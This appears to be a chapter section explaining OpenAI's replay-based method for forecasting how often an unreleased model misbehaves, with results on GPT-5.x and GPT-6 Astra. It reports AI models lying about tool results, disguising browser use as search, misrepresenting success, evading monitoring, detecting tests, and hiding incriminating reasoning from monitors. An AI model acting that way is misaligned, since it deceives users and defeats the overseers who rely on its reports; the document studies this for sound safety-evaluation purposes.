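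## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

Andon Labs copies a running shop with its whole history and lets a new model continue from there. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, published in June 2026, does something similar with ChatGPT conversations on a much larger scale, to forecast before release how often a model will misbehave. The history in each test is organic context, so a good forecast doesn't depend on anyone's skill at inventing users, though other sources of error remain.

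### Five steps and one rate

Suppose a woman has sent ChatGPT forty messages about her flat, and the last one asks whether she was wrong to shout at her landlord. GPT-5.2 answered at the time. Deployment Simulation keeps the chat up to and including her fortieth message, discards the answer, and has the unreleased GPT-5.4 write a new one. The part it keeps is a conversation prefix. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

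1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and cut each conversation off after the drawn message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setup as close to the real product as possible.
3. Run an automated audit over these replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the grading instructions, and count how often each kind occurs.
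5. After release, apply the same grading to real traffic and compare.

Call the new model X and the current one Y. If D_Y(h) is the probability of drawing prefix h from Y's conversations, and p_c(h) the probability that X's next reply shows misbehaviour c, the forecast is

r_c(X → Y) = Σ D_Y(h) · p_c(h).

This is the rate from the first section, with last month's real use standing in for use of X after release. Once users are talking to X, the true rate r_c(X) will be an average over a somewhat different distribution, D_X. Each draw picks a user message, so a chat with 200 user messages is a hundred times as likely to be drawn from as a chat with two. Long histories therefore have the same weight as in a per-message rate, but Williams and colleagues don't report separate rates for them.

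### How good the forecasts were

The study covered four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data. A grader model checked the last reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forms of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task. These are dispositions, but sycophancy isn't among them. The closest categories are emotional reliance, where the model encourages unhealthy dependence on itself, and a mental-health category for replies that reinforce delusions.

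The main comparison was with OpenAI's usual safety tests. These also use real conversations, but ones chosen because earlier models had misbehaved in them, so they have the same kind of selection bias as PersistBench's memory stores. Both methods cover nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 rates over three releases. Thirteen of these changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change for 12 of the 13 (92%), and the usual tests did so for 7 (54%).

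Three of the difficult prompts' six wrong predictions were about extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so that test could only predict no change. Without extremism, the replays were right 9 times out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 times out of 10, a much smaller advantage for the replays. The replays were right about extremism all three times, but the rates they forecast were about one in 100,000, so one or two extra cases might have reversed some of those predictions.

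Williams and colleagues measure forecast error by dividing the larger of the forecast and true rates by the smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
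|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts it doubts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replays forecast the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, and a company would want to know about such a change before a release. But over all 20 categories, they did no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. They came closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20. Among the categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, they came closer in 8 of 11. Testers don't know in advance which rates will change, so to catch the changes they have to accept some extra error on the stable rates.

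Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. They improved the replay software after the release and registered new forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They later found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, and correcting these made their own method look worse by comparison. This openness makes the results more credible, though no outsider can check them against OpenAI's private logs.

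The third step, the audit, also had a real case to find. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a web search. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an audit of replays run afterwards did find it. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would notice any new fault that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A fault with 20 expected cases appears fewer than ten times with a probability of only 0.5%. The audit should therefore catch anything that occurs in more than

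20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.003%

of replies. It found nothing new. The assumption about the audit's sensitivity rests mostly on calculator hacking, which was fairly common when it appeared.

### Why one forecast was off by a factor of 21

Calculator hacking was also the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The replays suggested that it would nearly disappear, and it tripled. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which was possible only after release. The error then splits into two factors:

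r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] · [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first factor compares replays of the same model in the same setup on two sets of conversations, so it measures the error from using GPT-5.2's history. The second compares GPT-5.4's replays with its real behaviour on the same kind of conversations, so it measures the error from the replay environment. The first error was at most about 2.5-fold in every category, so for calculator hacking the environment must account for a factor of at least 21/2.5, or about 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that sampled replies differently from the real product, and they have since changed that software.

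This result is encouraging for anyone who has to test a model on another model's history. Earlier sections gave reason to worry about this, because a model treats whatever is in the assistant's turns as its own. Here the borrowed history did limited damage, even though it also came from different weeks and different users. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, so the result provides little evidence about what happens when Claude continues a history written by GPT 4.1 Mini, as in the study of the 38 students.

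The mix of conversations also shifts while a single model is in use. In the median category, rates varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of that. Williams and colleagues conclude that prefixes from the most recent weeks would probably have given better forecasts.

### Can the model tell a replay from real use?

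Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort a test, but it can also be used to measure how closely the test resembles real use. Because the model under test may notice differences that a classifier or a human reviewer misses (see the first section), Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to judge transcripts of GPT-5.2.

The transcripts came from real conversations, from replays of GPT-5.2 on its own conversations, and from six groups of traditional tests, including coding benchmarks, maths problems and tests for scheming. A fresh copy of the model read each one and classified it as real use or a test. It labelled 5.38% of the real conversations as tests, 5.12% of the replays, and between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in each traditional group.

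By the first section's rule for classifiers, the total variation distance is at least the gap between the shares that the detector labels as tests. For the traditional tests this gives

0.989 − 0.054 = 0.935,

which is close to the maximum of 1. For the replays it gives

0.0538 − 0.0512 = 0.0026.

The first figure is conclusive for the traditional tests. The second is only a lower limit on the distance, which could be much larger. The detector seems to have relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. A replay keeps the real user's format, and only the last reply is new. Training a detector to tell replays from originals might reveal other differences. Most of the false alarms in real traffic came from people testing the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

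Even a true distance of 0.0026 would allow serious errors, because the bound from the first section limits the difference between two rates, not their ratio. That distance allows a gap of 260 cases per 100,000 replies, which is more than most of the rates in the table. The 21-fold error on calculator hacking is a gap of 33.5 cases per 100,000, so a distance of about 0.0003 could produce it. For behaviour this rare, no realistic test of resemblance can replace the fifth step, in which OpenAI checks the forecast against what happened.

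Two other measures came from monitors that read the model's written reasoning. The first was how often the model stated that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. This happened in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replays and 26.8% of the scheming tests. The second was how often the model engaged in metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it. This happened in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of replays and 62% of the scheming tests. The replays are slightly lower on all three measures. A commenter on the forum version of the paper by Williams and colleagues suggested that this is because a model tends to suspect a test when a tool fails or a file has changed unexpectedly, and this happens less in replays that don't simulate tools.

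A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better in it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in agent safety tests and when making the same kind of decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results a great deal, and correct and incorrect descriptions changed them in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. An artificial history could mislead a model about what is wanted even if the model never thinks it is being tested.

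### Simulated tools

An agent's next turn may involve hundreds of tool calls, which depend on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI also can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, because the test could cause the damage it is meant to forecast. So a second language model simulates the tools by generating their results.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given the coding agent Codex. They gave the simulator the original conversation with its tool results, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. The simulator can return the original result if the new model makes the same call as the old one, and it can run calls that need only the code.

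A discriminator, another language model, then saw a real final turn and a simulated one in random order and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated turn 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help and 49.5% when it had all of it, where 50% is chance. GPT-5.4 had written the real turns and GPT-5.5 the simulated ones, and OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The two sets of transcripts therefore differed in the behaviour of interest, but the discriminator couldn't tell them apart because such behaviour is too rare to show up in most pairs. The simulated tools did well on a more relevant check, in which GPT-5.4 replayed its own traffic and its misbehaviour rates came out close to the real ones.

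By September 2026, the method was part of a release decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replays of 54,218 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's. The discriminator mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, so it did somewhat better than chance.

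Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Newer models may recognize the simulation, or they may suspect a test more often in real work too. The original traffic came from a mixture of models, so it doesn't show how often Astra would have suspected a test if it had done the same tasks for real. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

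However, the monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop could come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning. Replaying real conversations doesn't help with this, because the same monitor judges both the replays and the real conversations.

### WildChat as a public substitute

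Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public collection, could replace them. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, when its makers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the chats. The researchers had three GPT-5-series models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

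Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is surprisingly good, given that the prompts are two or three years old and came from people who knew that strangers would read them. External researchers usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on the deception-type categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though this difference could be due to chance.

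*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models, and 95% of its WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a fault that occurs once in 300 replies from one that occurs once in 30,000, but not to show whether a fault has doubled. Replaying WildChat conversations did elicit calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although the original conversations could not have contained it.

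The forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to work in the background. They report errors about 37 times as large in these categories as in the others. That is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6-fold they give for all eight deception-type categories, six of which are the agent-related ones. An error by this measure can't be smaller than 1, so errors 37 times as large would have pushed the average far above 10. The two figures must come from different calculations. A separate statistical comparison, which allows for the small number of cases, also found the agent categories significantly worse, so the evidence is stronger for the direction of the gap than for its size.

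About 67% of the sampled conversations had two user turns or fewer, and in 3% the user had only said hello. By the second message, a model has hardly any history to influence its reply. WildChat's conversations are real, but they are a worse stand-in for weeks of accumulated use than a generated history that at least has the right length. Sheahan and Carroll call for public collections of long conversations with tools and several sessions.

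Such material is starting to appear for coding agents. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in a similar share. Zhang didn't replay the sessions with other models, but other researchers could do this with the public ones.

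### Agreement with a synthetic test

Sheahan and Carroll's study also contains strong evidence in favour of synthetic tests. Petri, a tool from Anthropic, has a language model invent multi-turn conversations to draw out serious misbehaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight. Nothing in it comes from real users. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four companies, and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of faults to look for. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published chart of Petri scores.

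The two tests used very different prompts but ranked the eleven models in almost the same order. The rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models, which means that one model was two places off, two others were one place off, and the other eight matched exactly.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two readings of this agreement and don't know which is right. The first is that models have a general tendency to behave well or badly, which shows in a two-line question about homework as well as in an invented conspiracy. Synthetic tests and public collections of short chats would then both be sound ways to rank models. The more cautious reading is that Petri's overall score may depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, that have little to do with the dramatic scenarios. In that case both tests measure the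 general quality of a model, and their agreement shows little about rare and serious behaviour.

The models' release dates somewhat support the cautious reading. Both sets of scores follow a similar trend over time, and any two measures on which newer models tend to do better will rank a mix of old and new models similarly. A sharper test would compare models released in the same few months. Two smaller doubts are that Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some model names in the Petri chart from release dates, and that an OpenAI model judged other OpenAI models. When they repeated the judging with o3, the order of the 15 models barely changed, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

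Neither reading says anything about rates. The share of bad behaviour in Petri's conversations depends on how hard the invented scenarios push.

### What a replay leaves out

A replay covers only one reply, so, like a scripted history, it misses how a model's replies affect the rest of the conversation. If the new model is a little more agreeable than the old one, its replies will change what users write next, and they will also become part of the context the model reads later. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement. That is somewhat reassuring for the 20 behaviours they track, most of which can show up in a single reply.

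Emotional reliance is the tracked behaviour one would most expect to build up over a long relationship. Its forecast was too low by a factor of three, and predicted a slight fall when the real rate rose two and a half times. GPT-5.2's conversations never caused an error above about 2.5-fold, so the replay environment must have contributed to this one. Still, one category in one release is too little to show that replays miss gradual attachment. Replaying separately from the tenth, hundredth and thousandth message of long chats could test this.

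The ChatGPT study also excluded much of the traffic, including temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everything that reaches the models through Codex or other companies' software. The sample therefore leaves out someone who uploads her tenancy agreement and argues about it for a month. It also leaves out anyone who refused to share data, and people with more sensitive problems may well refuse more often.

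New features have no past conversations to replay. In late September 2026 OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", which are always-on agents, to the GPT-6 Astra card. No sample of ordinary chats shows what a context looks like after such an agent has run for two months. A simulated history has faults, but it is available on the first day. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that replay works after such jumps in what a model can do.

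Replay also misses very rare failures, as any random sample would. OpenAI puts the detection limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky prefixes and correcting for it with weights, much as the researcher in the first section could weight conversations with and without a memory profile.

The paper never mentions stored memories, so it is unclear whether the replayed contexts included ChatGPT's notes about users. It describes a prefix as the conversation up to a user message, and the notes come from outside the conversation. OpenAI may have inserted the notes as they stood at the time or left them out. It removed account-linked identifiers and identifying details before the replays, which would have changed some of the notes if they were included.

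If the replays had no memories, the effect would be part of what Williams and colleagues call environment error, because GPT-5.4 in real use had the notes and GPT-5.4 in the replay didn't. For common behaviour the damage might be modest, as in the first section's example of flattery. For a rare fault that memories provoke, the forecast could be several times too low. Suppose that a fifth of contexts contain notes, and that a fault appears in 0.2% of replies with notes and 0.01% without. The true rate is

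0.2 · 0.002 + 0.8 · 0.0001 = 0.00048,

or 48 cases per 100,000 replies. A replay without notes would find 10.

OpenAI could measure this by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations twice, once with the notes and once without. It would need a saved copy of each user's notes from the day of the conversation, because ChatGPT keeps revising them.
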